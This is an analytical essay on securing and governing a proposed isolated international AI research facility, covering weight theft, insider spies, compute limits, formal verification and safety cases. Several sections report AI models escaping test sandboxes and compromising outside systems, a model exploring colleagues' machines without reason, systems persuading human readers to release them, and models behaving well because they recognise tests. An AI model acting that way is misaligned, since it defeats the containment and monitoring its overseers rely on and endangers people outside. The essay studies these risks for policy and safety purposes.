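A network limit works only if nobody can walk out with a drive. A one-terabyte memory card is about the size of a fingernail, and an employee with direct access could fill a portable drive within minutes. The facility would need to disable the ports on its computers, ban personal devices and search everyone who leaves.

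Some of RAND's experts thought data limits would be extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate research. The disruption would probably be smaller on the Island than at a company, because the Island's scientists could do most of their work inside the protected area.

RAND's strict limit of 13,000 bits per second would still let a system send more than 200 words every second, or a long research paper in under a minute. The limit protects the weights because they are so large, but it does much less to protect ideas or to stop an AI system from sending someone instructions.

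### Spies on the staff

Letting scientists use a model without being able to copy it would reduce the risk from insiders. At RAND's third security level, most staff would work through software that answers questions or runs approved experiments but never reveals the weights. A scientist who was a spy could then steal much less.

Limiting access to the weights is hardest for the researchers the Island would need most. Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model, and RAND noted that popular software for this work gives users full access to the weights. These researchers could work in a sealed room with no network connection, but the facility would still have to trust them or search them very thoroughly. RAND suggested that at the third level, no more than 50 people should have such direct access and no more than 20 should be able to make copies. Some of its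 experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such cuts were unnecessary or impossible.

Several Soviet sources worked inside the Manhattan Project, which Hausenloy and colleagues cited as proof that a large organisation can keep a secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, separately passed on information about the same design, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other.

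The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb in August 1949. American intelligence analysts had thought 1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet test. Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved, and Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without them. But the FBI did not identify Fuchs as a spy until 1949, four years after he handed over the design.

Fuchs is a particularly awkward example for an international facility because the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. He had been a communist in Germany before he fled to Britain, became a citizen and came to Los Alamos with a group of British scientists. MAGIC would have to accept similar assurances from many governments, some of which would be rivals. Each government would know its own citizens best, but it could also recruit them as spies most easily.

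Dividing up the research, as Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, might have limited what other spies learned, but it would not have stopped Fuchs, who gave away secrets about the part of the bomb he worked on. It also would not stop a researcher at MAGIC who invented an important training method from telling someone about it.

RAND took up this problem in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which deals with the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. A company can lock its weights in one place, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Someone can give a method away in a brief conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. RAND identified 44 ways such knowledge could leak and proposed a separate set of five security levels for it.

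A stolen training method would be less immediately useful than stolen weights. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make plutonium after Fuchs gave it the bomb design, and a country that stole a training method would still need enough chips to train a model. If governments controlled those chips, they might have time to react. A country that stole weights could skip training, which is the expensive part, and just run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of output.

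Better screening would help, but it has limits. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. This is a good reason to train staff to report their concerns, but it also suggests that in most cases nobody noticed anything, and the figure excludes spies who were never caught.

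Thiergart and colleagues want employees in the most sensitive areas to pass the strictest of five tiers of vetting and to work in pairs. They aren't sure that a private company can vet people well enough to stop the strongest states, so a government may have to help. An international facility would presumably have that help, but its members would first have to agree on which government's checks to trust.

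### Attackers who use AI

RAND's levels assume that the strongest attacks need many skilled people, so only a few states can carry them out. AI is making that assumption less reliable. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. By November it had given that rating to two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. If a criminal gang can use AI to do the work of a large state agency, a building designed to stop criminals is no longer secure enough.

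AI can also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI expects its models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders benefit more. A defender can fix its own systems, but it has to deal with every serious weakness, while an attacker may need only one.

A successful ban on advanced AI elsewhere would help the facility keep thieves out, because its guards could use better AI than anyone outside, provided they could trust it. But it would also make containment harder relative to the facility's other security tasks, because the most capable hacker in the world might be a system inside the building. The guards would then have to decide whether to let one powerful AI system protect them from another, before they knew whether either was aligned.

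### AI systems that got out in 2026

Developers normally test AI models in sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during testing, but they did not have to escape because somebody had accidentally given them internet access.

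OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its sandboxes. It also redesigned its network so that no single failure would give a model access to the internet. Under rules it announced in August, automatic monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff then had to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered, so a company in a close race would have a reason to cut it back.

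These changes did not prevent a second incident. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access through a gap left by a configuration error.

On 23 October Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that the company would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. OpenAI gave more details in November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises:

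- The company trains its models without live internet access.
- Teams of its own models try to get out of the sandboxes or reach the internet, so that engineers can find weaknesses first.
- If a research model does reach the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work.
- A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. It also stops the most advanced research models if the central system itself becomes unavailable.

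The amount of data that could leave in 35 seconds depends on the speed of the connection. A one-megabit-per-second link would carry only about four megabytes, a tiny fraction of a one-terabyte model. At 100 gigabits per second, a speed that data centres commonly use, nearly half the model could leave. A fast halt is therefore much more useful with a slow connection. But even the slow link could carry several books' worth of text in that time, and the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system orders the halt.

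The new rules are an improvement and bring OpenAI's training closer to what Hogarth had in mind, but they isolate models only partially. After a model passes a safety review, OpenAI's employees can use it with access to the internet and the company's own systems, whereas on the Island it would stay isolated until it was provably safe. OpenAI also did not claim that its sandboxes were impossible to breach.

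The incidents show that capable models can exploit ordinary mistakes, and that a company with strong reasons to fix its defences can miss something the first time. They also show that monitoring can work, since OpenAI's monitors caught the September incident. California's attorney general thinks such incidents were much more common. In November the state sued OpenAI over at least 80 alleged escapes from test environments and asked a court to order safeguards.

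This evidence does not prove that a purpose-built facility would fail. OpenAI's research computers were part of a large working network, where someone could open a connection by mistake. A properly air-gapped facility would have no cable to the outside that someone could leave connected. But the 300 accidental contacts a year on secret government networks suggest that real facilities are seldom as isolated as planned.

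The incidents are even less informative about superintelligence. If OpenAI's sandboxes hold from now on, that will show only that they can contain the models OpenAI has tested in them. A system much better at finding weaknesses might find one that neither the engineers nor the models testing the sandboxes have thought of. It might also behave well during tests because it recognises them. The contributor who introduced Plan A estimated that such measures could contain systems up to roughly the level of a top human expert. That seems a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it near that level.

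Monitoring is also getting harder as models improve, as AISI reported in December 2026.

### The people who read the answers

An AI system that never communicates with anyone is easy to contain but useless. Scientists on the Island would build AI systems to learn how they behave and, eventually, to use what they produce, so someone has to read the output. Even with every cable cut, the systems would still be connected to the outside world through that person, who goes home at night, talks to colleagues and advises governments.

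A system could affect the world through its readers in at least two ways. It might persuade one of them to do something, such as relaxing a rule or carrying out a file. Or it might give them something useful with a hidden flaw, such as a computer program or the design of a new chip. Nobody in the second case would have to break a rule, because the staff would release the product themselves after failing to find the flaw. (The next section examines how they might judge whether a system is safe enough to release.)

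Security officers ordinarily screen staff for debts, secret loyalties and other signs that a foreign agency could recruit them. This screening isn't designed for an AI system, which might persuade a loyal and conscientious scientist that helping it would save lives. The system could also talk to the same scientist every day for months and learn which arguments work.

The best-known attempt to test whether a confined AI could talk its way out is an informal game that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing in 2002. Yudkowsky played the AI and tried to persuade another person, by text alone, to let it out. By his account he won three games out of five, although the other players had said beforehand that they would refuse. The games are weak evidence because there were very few of them, the players kept the conversations secret, and a bad decision would not have caused a real catastrophe.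 But they do show that some people who are confident they could resist are wrong.

The facility could restrict communication with the AI system. It could require several people to review each answer and forbid anyone from talking to the system alone. Staff could ask only questions whose answers they can check, such as requests for a mathematical proof that a separate program can verify. The facility could also keep most employees from seeing the answers.

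These restrictions would reduce the danger but somewhat hinder the research. Alignment researchers need long conversations with a system to learn how it behaves, and many valuable answers are hard to check. A superintelligent system's plan for curing a disease might depend on biology that no human understands. If the people reading the system's answers may accept only what they can verify, they will have to reject a lot of its best work, and the governments that pay for the facility may ask them to be less careful.

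### One target

Putting everything in one place makes theft and escape easier to prevent, because there are fewer doors, networks and employees to watch. RAND considered it essential to keep all copies of the weights in a small number of controlled places. Thiergart and colleagues would let a secure network connect several sites but would keep each set of computers that handles the weights inside a single building. They aren't sure that anyone can protect long-distance connections against the strongest states. If no one can, staff would have to move large files between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it impractical to train a model at several sites at once. That is a serious problem for the network of laboratories that the MAGIC paper suggested as a fallback.

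Keeping a model at fewer sites can lower the chance that it is stolen. Suppose ten laboratories each hold a copy of the same model, and each has a 5% chance of losing it to thieves in a given year. If the risks are independent, there is about a 40% chance that thieves get the model from at least one laboratory, compared with 5% if a single laboratory with the same defences held the only copy. These figures are invented, and the gap would be smaller in practice if all ten laboratories used the same equipment and had the same weaknesses.

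A single site would also attract more attackers. If the Island had the world's only advanced AI, every intelligence agency that wanted it would know where it was, and each could spend its whole budget on one building. In the example, one site would be worse than ten only if the concentrated attacks raised the risk from 5% to over 40%. That is possible, particularly if the facility opens before anyone has achieved RAND's fifth level.

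Some attackers might use force instead of stealth. RAND's list of threats includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, and it warned that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use force or hacking at home. The host government would control the roads, the electricity and the local police. If the host were Singapore, as Hausenloy and colleagues suggested, its good relations with the United States and China might discourage an attack, but neither its army nor the facility's guards could stop a great power from seizing or destroying the building.

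Concentrating the work at one site is also dangerous because a fire, war or act of sabotage could destroy most of the world's most advanced safety research in a day and kill many of the people who understand it. The members could keep a backup in another country, which would protect against fire and bombing but give thieves a second target.

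## Whether isolation would make AI safer

A secure building gives scientists time, but they still have to learn how to make AI systems safe. The Island's scientists would therefore need to do better alignment work than researchers now do at competing companies, universities and government institutes. They would also have to succeed completely at some point, because Hogarth proposed releasing systems for commercial use only once they were provably safe.

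### Research without a release date

The best argument for taking safety research away from companies is that deadlines can lead them to neglect security. Months before OpenAI's models escaped during testing in 2026, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't doing enough about security. The executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible so that models could be released on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

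The Island would have no customers waiting for a product, so its scientists could spend a year studying one strange result. Under MAGIC's rules, they would have to stop building if they couldn't show that a system was safe. Companies can stop too, as OpenAI did that August when it put its largest training run on hold, according to Constantin. But a company that stops for a year has to expect its competitors to overtake it.

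Alignment researchers would also get better access to the strongest models. Those outside the AI companies mostly have to study weaker models or ask permission to run tests. At the facility they could work on the strongest models every day and study their internal workings, which companies rarely show to outsiders.

These advantages come mostly from the ban on competitors and the facility's public funding, and the air gap adds little to them. If nobody else could build advanced AI, a laboratory with an internet connection could also take its time. If the ban failed, the air gap would not relieve the pressure to hurry. The air gap also has a disadvantage, because it separates the researchers from people who could correct them.

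### One laboratory's mistakes

Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so it is useful to have several groups trying different ones. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, considers what would happen if Western AGI projects merged, and points out that competition can encourage safety as well as haste. Rivals have a reason to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products, at least when customers can tell the difference. A merger would leave fewer people with both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice.

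The Straits Times article reports that independent researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI, which the company at first dismissed. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, defended this kind of outside help in a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that nobody could reach superintelligence safely unless the people closest to the risks could work openly with one another and with outside experts. OpenAI accused the three of a breach of trust over sensitive information, which they dispute, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. An isolated facility could invite outside experts in, but they would need security clearance and could not discuss most of what they saw.

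Supporters of a single facility can reply that it could pursue several approaches. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends giving each research agenda its own team, and merging teams only if one direction looks particularly promising. This would preserve some variety, but the teams would still share an employer, a budget and probably a view of what counts as success. A scientist who thought the Island's whole approach was wrong also could not legally leave and start another AI lab, as a group of researchers who disagreed with OpenAI's direction did when they founded Anthropic in 2021.

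Another reply is that variety helps safety research, but each separate attempt to build superintelligence is another chance to build a misaligned one. A sensible division of labour would let many outside groups study theory and small models while one facility ran the experiments that could end in disaster. MAGIC's compute limit would allow this in principle, but it would work only if results from small models applied to much larger ones and the facility told outsiders enough about its systems for their research to be relevant.

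A monopoly can also create pressure to show results. Forethought noted that teams inside a single project might race each other. Governments that had paid for the facility for ten years would want new medicines, and they could not easily tell whether the problem was hard or the staff were slow without another laboratory for comparison. NASA had no American rival in human spaceflight in January 1986. Engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters advised against launching Challenger in freezing weather that month, but NASA officials objected and the company's managers gave way. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members.

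### Learning from use

Companies learn a great deal about their models from customers. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded this, quoting Anthropic's chief executive on abilities that are discovered only after a million people have used a model. The Island would not have this evidence before release.

An isolated facility would have fewer users than a public release, and they might also use the model differently. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every million conversations, and 500 scientists at the facility each hold 40 conversations a day. They would need 150 days to reach about three million conversations, which would give them a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. Software that imitates users could reach that number much faster. But this calculation assumes that the scientists' conversations are like everyone else's. A model might fail only when a lonely teenager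 talks to it every night for months, or when a fraudster asks for help in a language that nobody at the facility speaks. More conversations between scientists and the model would not reveal such failures.

Use by staff can still reveal a lot. In July 2026 OpenAI described how it tested new safeguards by replaying cases in which a model had misbehaved while its employees were using it. The safeguards caught considerably more of this behaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared and started exploring other machines without a good reason, including some belonging to other employees. The Island's scientists could run similar tests without releasing anything. However, OpenAI's employees were doing ordinary work with live systems, and an air-gapped facility would have to build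 a convincing imitation of those systems.

The defenders' best argument is that the first serious mistake with a superintelligent system might be irreversible. A company can release a chatbot, see what goes wrong and fix it, because a chatbot's mistakes are usually small. If a mistake might be irreversible, wide release is an unacceptable way to gather evidence, however informative it would be. This argument is persuasive for superintelligence, but much less so for the GPT-4-level models on which MAGIC's researchers would have started, which the public was already using.

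### What a proof would show

Hogarth's release test appears to avoid the need for such evidence, because a mathematical proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including those nobody has tried. But the proof shows only that a machine meets a written specification, so much depends on the specification and the assumptions.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system decide when a pump gives a patient a painkiller. Each command to the pump delivers one milligram. The engineers specify that the pump must never deliver more than 10 milligrams in any 60 minutes, and they put a small program between the AI system and the pump. Whenever the system sends a command, the program counts the doses from the previous 60 minutes and blocks the command if there were 10.

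The engineers can prove that this works. For the pump to deliver 11 doses within 60 minutes, the program would have to allow an eleventh dose after counting 10, which it never does. The proof holds however clever or malicious the AI system is, because it assumes nothing about the system's abilities or goals.

The patient can still die, because the engineers limited the hourly dose but forgot that the drug builds up in the body. If the AI system orders the permitted 10 milligrams every hour and the patient's body clears only 4, the amount in the body rises by about 6 milligrams an hour. If 50 milligrams is lethal, the patient will be dead within nine hours, even though the pump met its specification the whole time.

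The assumptions can fail too. If a nurse loads a double-strength vial, each command delivers two milligrams and the patient can get 20 in an hour. The proof contains no error, but it assumed one milligram per command.

A good engineer would think of both problems, since hospitals have used such pumps for decades. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence. Its engineers would have to list in advance every way it could do harm, and a misaligned system might look for any they had missed.

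### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think they can manage these difficulties. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) is a position paper by 17 of them, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They proposed that every guaranteed safe system come with:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which sets out the property that the system must have
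- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model and produces a guarantee with numbers in it

In the hospital case, the world model includes the assumption that each command delivers one milligram, the specification is the hourly limit, and the engineers' argument takes the place of the verifier. The guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute proof.

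The world model only has to describe what is relevant to the specification, and where feasible it should exaggerate the possible effects. The hospital's engineers might assume that every vial is double strength and allow only five commands an hour. That would deal with the nurse's mistake and, by luck, also slow the build-up of the drug to one milligram an hour. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a research programme on this approach.

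Critics think formal verification mostly relocates the problem. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a specialist in software testing, argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone would still have to convince him that the world model matched the real world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent their time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson wrote in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers had understood the practical limits of formal proofs for decades. He urged extreme scepticism towards claims that these proofs would soon give strong guarantees against major threats from AI. A contributor to the position paper considered these the two most substantive published criticisms and answered them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

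Supporters reply that ordinary engineering standards, such as those for bridges, are too low for a hostile AI system, which might search for weaknesses in its safeguards. They therefore want a guarantee that covers every attack available to a given class of opponents. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark went further and wanted proof in the strong sense that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, rather than in the weak sense of "persuading some judge".

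Physics sets some firm limits, such as how much data any system, however clever, can send down a cable. But it is much harder to see which law of physics would stop a system from giving a government bad advice. Tegmark's argument is a good reason to want a proof, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce one for a general-purpose system.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that, under certain strict definitions, no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. "Safe" means that the system never makes a false claim, "trusted" means that people assume it is safe, and "generally intelligent" means that it always does at least as well as humans. A similar example is a short program that asks the AI system whether the program will ever stop. The program stops if the system answers no, and runs forever if the system answers yes or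 declines to answer.

Either answer would be false, so a safe system has to decline, and the program never stops. A person who trusts the system can work out that the program never stops and say so, but the system can't, because saying it would make it untrue. The theorem rules out a perfect system in this sense, but it has little bearing on the Island's release test. Governments would accept a superintelligent system that sometimes declined to answer a trick question, and they would worry more about harmful actions than about false claims.

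The most practical progress since 2024 has been on the software around AI systems. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that such software can enforce a rule on every action an AI agent tries to take through it, whatever the agent decides to do. The hospital's dose-counting program uses the same idea. A computer checked the proof, and Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small program for running AI agents. They used AI to write the specification and the proof, with restrictions that kept it from writing a specification that was true by definition. The guarantee covers only the actions and events included in the proof's model of the software. It would be valuable for the Island's internal barriers, but it couldn't show that the advice passing through them was good.

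### Why faster proof-writing is not enough

Until recently, one of the strongest practical objections to proofs was that people found them too slow and expensive to write. That objection is much weaker now that AI has produced very long formal proofs, in which a computer checks every step. One proves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

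If AI can do that, it may soon be able to prove that an operating system or sandbox meets its specification, which would greatly help the Island's security staff. Tegmark had predicted something similar for proofs about computer code.

Specifying safety is difficult in a different way. The Riemann hypothesis has had a short, exact statement for more than 160 years, but no one has an equally exact statement of "this system will not harm people". Harm depends on facts about bodies and societies, and on values that people dispute. A specification would have to distinguish a system that persuades someone to take a better job from one that manipulates them into it, even though both may use the same words. The facility's member governments would probably disagree about where to draw that line.

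The world model is just as hard to write. Unlike a mathematical proof, which needs no information about the world outside mathematics, a proof about a superintelligent adviser would require predicting how voters, investors and generals would react to its advice. Knowing about the system might also change their behaviour.

If the facility released only what could be proved safe, staff could release a mathematical proof, or a controller for a machine whose behaviour engineers understand well. There is no known way to prove that a general-purpose superintelligent system is safe, and writing proofs faster will not provide one unless somebody works out what to prove.

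### Safety cases

Most dangerous industries, including aviation and nuclear power, rely on safety cases, which are less demanding than proofs of safety. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The evidence can include proofs, but also test results, records of past failures and expert judgement. A safety case allows for some remaining risk.

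After its models escaped, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. The company stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each more capable model behaves in new and complex ways.

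*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the journalist 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes the main rules in OpenAI's guidelines for training AI safely. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety argument for a training run and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the argument, and each can veto the run. If staff discover a new problem that undermines the argument, they start a plan to pause every run it affects. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence.

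These are good rules, and a company adopted them without an isolated facility or a treaty. But everyone with a veto works for the company, and most of them are responsible for its progress as well as its safety. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers dismissed in October, had co-led the safety-case programme.

A facility could use safety cases as its release test, which is probably the only version of Hogarth's condition that a general-purpose system could meet. However, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". An argument that a system is safe behind an air gap, with trained scientists reading its output, does not show that it is safe in a billion homes. The facility would need a new argument for release, and it would have little evidence for one because nobody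 outside would have used the system.

Hogarth's comparison with new drugs suggests a way round this. Drug companies test a medicine on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds, then on thousands. The facility could likewise lend a system to a few hospitals under close supervision and expand slowly. Staged release would produce the missing evidence, but it would mean letting a system out before anybody had proved it safe. It also relies on harm staying within the trial, as it does when a bad drug injures the volunteers who take it. A misaligned superintelligence might escape from the hospitals testing it. Somebody would therefore have to judge from indirect evidence whether the first trial of such a system was worth the risk.

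### Rules for a single laboratory

Hastings-Woodhouse has given the most detailed account of how one central project could make such judgements. She considered a US government project to build AGI, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. Her account draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Many of the rules she suggests have precedents in other industries, but no AI project has tested them as a package.

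| Feature | In a US project | At an international facility |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting triggers | Technical staff report to leaders at regular intervals, whenever compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. | Would carry over easily. |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can halt a training run for a short time. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people. | Would carry over, but members would have to replace the US president, who could also order a halt. |
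| Board | Independent technical experts can forbid a training run or a new use of a model. Congress gives them this power by law. | Would need a treaty, and agreement on who appoints the experts. |
| Audits | One team checks whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. Another estimates the risk of catastrophe. | Would carry over if members gave auditors full access. |
| Dissent | An employee can challenge a decision anonymously through a representative, before a panel of experts, and can appeal. | Would need new legal protection, because US whistleblower laws might not apply. |

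The reporting rules address the risk that a model becomes much more capable between scheduled tests. Hastings-Woodhouse measured growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. When she wrote, OpenAI's rules already called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. She wanted staff to report an ability well before it reached the level at which they would have to stop.

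Hastings-Woodhouse's pause rule resembles one in Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. An employee who saw something alarming would contact one designated person, who would carry out the halt. That person would not talk to the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would then have to justify the halt, possibly within an hour. She recognised that a saboteur could misuse this power, but thought that requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage. The risk could be greater at an international facility, where some members might want to slow the others down.

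The board would vote before and after a model's main training run, before staff used the model for research, and before the model gained access to new systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, and the board would need a supermajority to let the work continue. If the team could not make its case, the work would stop, even if nobody had found anything wrong.

Qualified board members would be hard to find. Hastings-Woodhouse cited a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She suggested recruiting from independent safety organisations. A long worldwide ban would make qualified outsiders even scarcer.

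She also proposed a hard limit on how much AI could speed up the project's research. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to do at least 30 times as much checking in the same period. An air gap would not help with this, because even a perfectly sealed facility could produce results faster than its scientists could understand them.

Hastings-Woodhouse did not think anyone could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time, and she wanted its leaders to prepare for that. An international facility would change this part of her analysis the most. The leaders of a US project would have to decide whether to wait while China carried on, and she warned that fear of falling behind could lead them to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. The Island's scientists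 could wait for years, as long as nobody else was doing the same work.

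## Whether dangerous work elsewhere could be stopped

The Island would protect nobody if another laboratory could build the same systems. Hogarth proposed making it illegal to build them elsewhere, and Hausenloy and colleagues defined the ban as a limit on compute. Whether such a ban could work depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs and whether inspectors could find that much if somebody tried to hide it.

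### Why the limits are on compute

Chips are easier to track than algorithms or data because they are physical objects. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, compared large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He thought chips would be easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build restrictions into them. Apple can already lock a stolen phone remotely. An AI chip could similarly be built to work only with a current licence, or to exchange data only with chips in an approved group.

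Besides TSMC and ASML, which Miotti pointed to, only a handful of chip designers are important. Five of them (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. The chips are also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The US and Chinese governments could therefore regulate most of it at home.

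### What 10^24 FLOP means in chips

The H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, can perform almost 10^15 operations per second in the arithmetic commonly used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so an effective rate of 4 × 10^14 is more realistic. At that rate, 1,000 chips would reach MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days.

| Number of H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
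|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The top row is relevant because Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. They priced 16 of these chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost roughly $31 million. Renting 1,000 chips for the 29-day run would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip per hour.

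That is very little for a leading AI company. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, or about $1.4 million every 20 minutes, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Many universities, banks and start-ups could afford it too. Heim's estimate of about 30 capable actors was for training a leading model in 2023, but far more organisations could now exceed MAGIC's limit. By the start of 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*), enough for 15,000 such runs at once.

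Today's leading models need much more computation to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a statement by Anthropic that most of the models it released this year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including training after the main run, and that many used considerably less. Another user replied that the statement doesn't rule out that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

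A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be fairly easy to enforce, because few organisations have 100,000 chips, but it would permit most of the models Anthropic released this year. A limit of 10^24 leaves a wider margin of safety, but inspectors would have to watch thousands of organisations instead of dozens. Aguirre gave a more permissive example, which capped training at 10^27 FLOP and running a model at 10^20 FLOP per second. The second cap equals about 250,000 H100s working at the effective rate above. He meant these caps to prevent runaway superintelligence, but conceded that a compute limit was unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless the limit was quite low.

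### What weakens a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by about two-thirds a year. If that rate has held since Hausenloy and colleagues proposed MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP in October 2023, a training run at the limit can now achieve what took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP then, slightly more than outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4. To stay as strict as it was, the limit would have to be about 3 × 10^22 FLOP today. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed that in a day, and 16 H100s could exceed it in about eight weeks.

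Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That equaled about two years of progress. Another such invention could make a limit on compute useless with little warning, which is one reason they would restrict research.

Supporters of restrictions on dangerous AI research think inspectors could enforce them because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. A medium-sized training run that used an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. But these checks rely on banned research needing many skilled people. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so a few people with enough chips might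 be able to do what once took a large team, and there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

Developers might also spread a training run over several sites. Chips training one model constantly exchange corrections to its weights, so companies usually put them close together and connect them with very fast cables, but engineers are getting better at training over slower connections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect companies to keep using a few large data centres while such training is legal. A government breaking an agreement would have good reason to split the work among smaller sites.

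One of the most promising remedies they discuss is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but allow only slow transfers in and out of the group. The group could still answer users' questions, because text files are small, but training across groups would be very slow. If a model has 100 billion parameters and the correction to each takes up two bytes, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. That would take more than two days at one megabyte per second, and a training run normally needs thousands of exchanges. Developers can compress the corrections or exchange them less often, so inspectors would need to set the cap well below what seems necessary. The cap also would not prevent a slow training run inside one group. At the effective rate used above, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in just over seven months.

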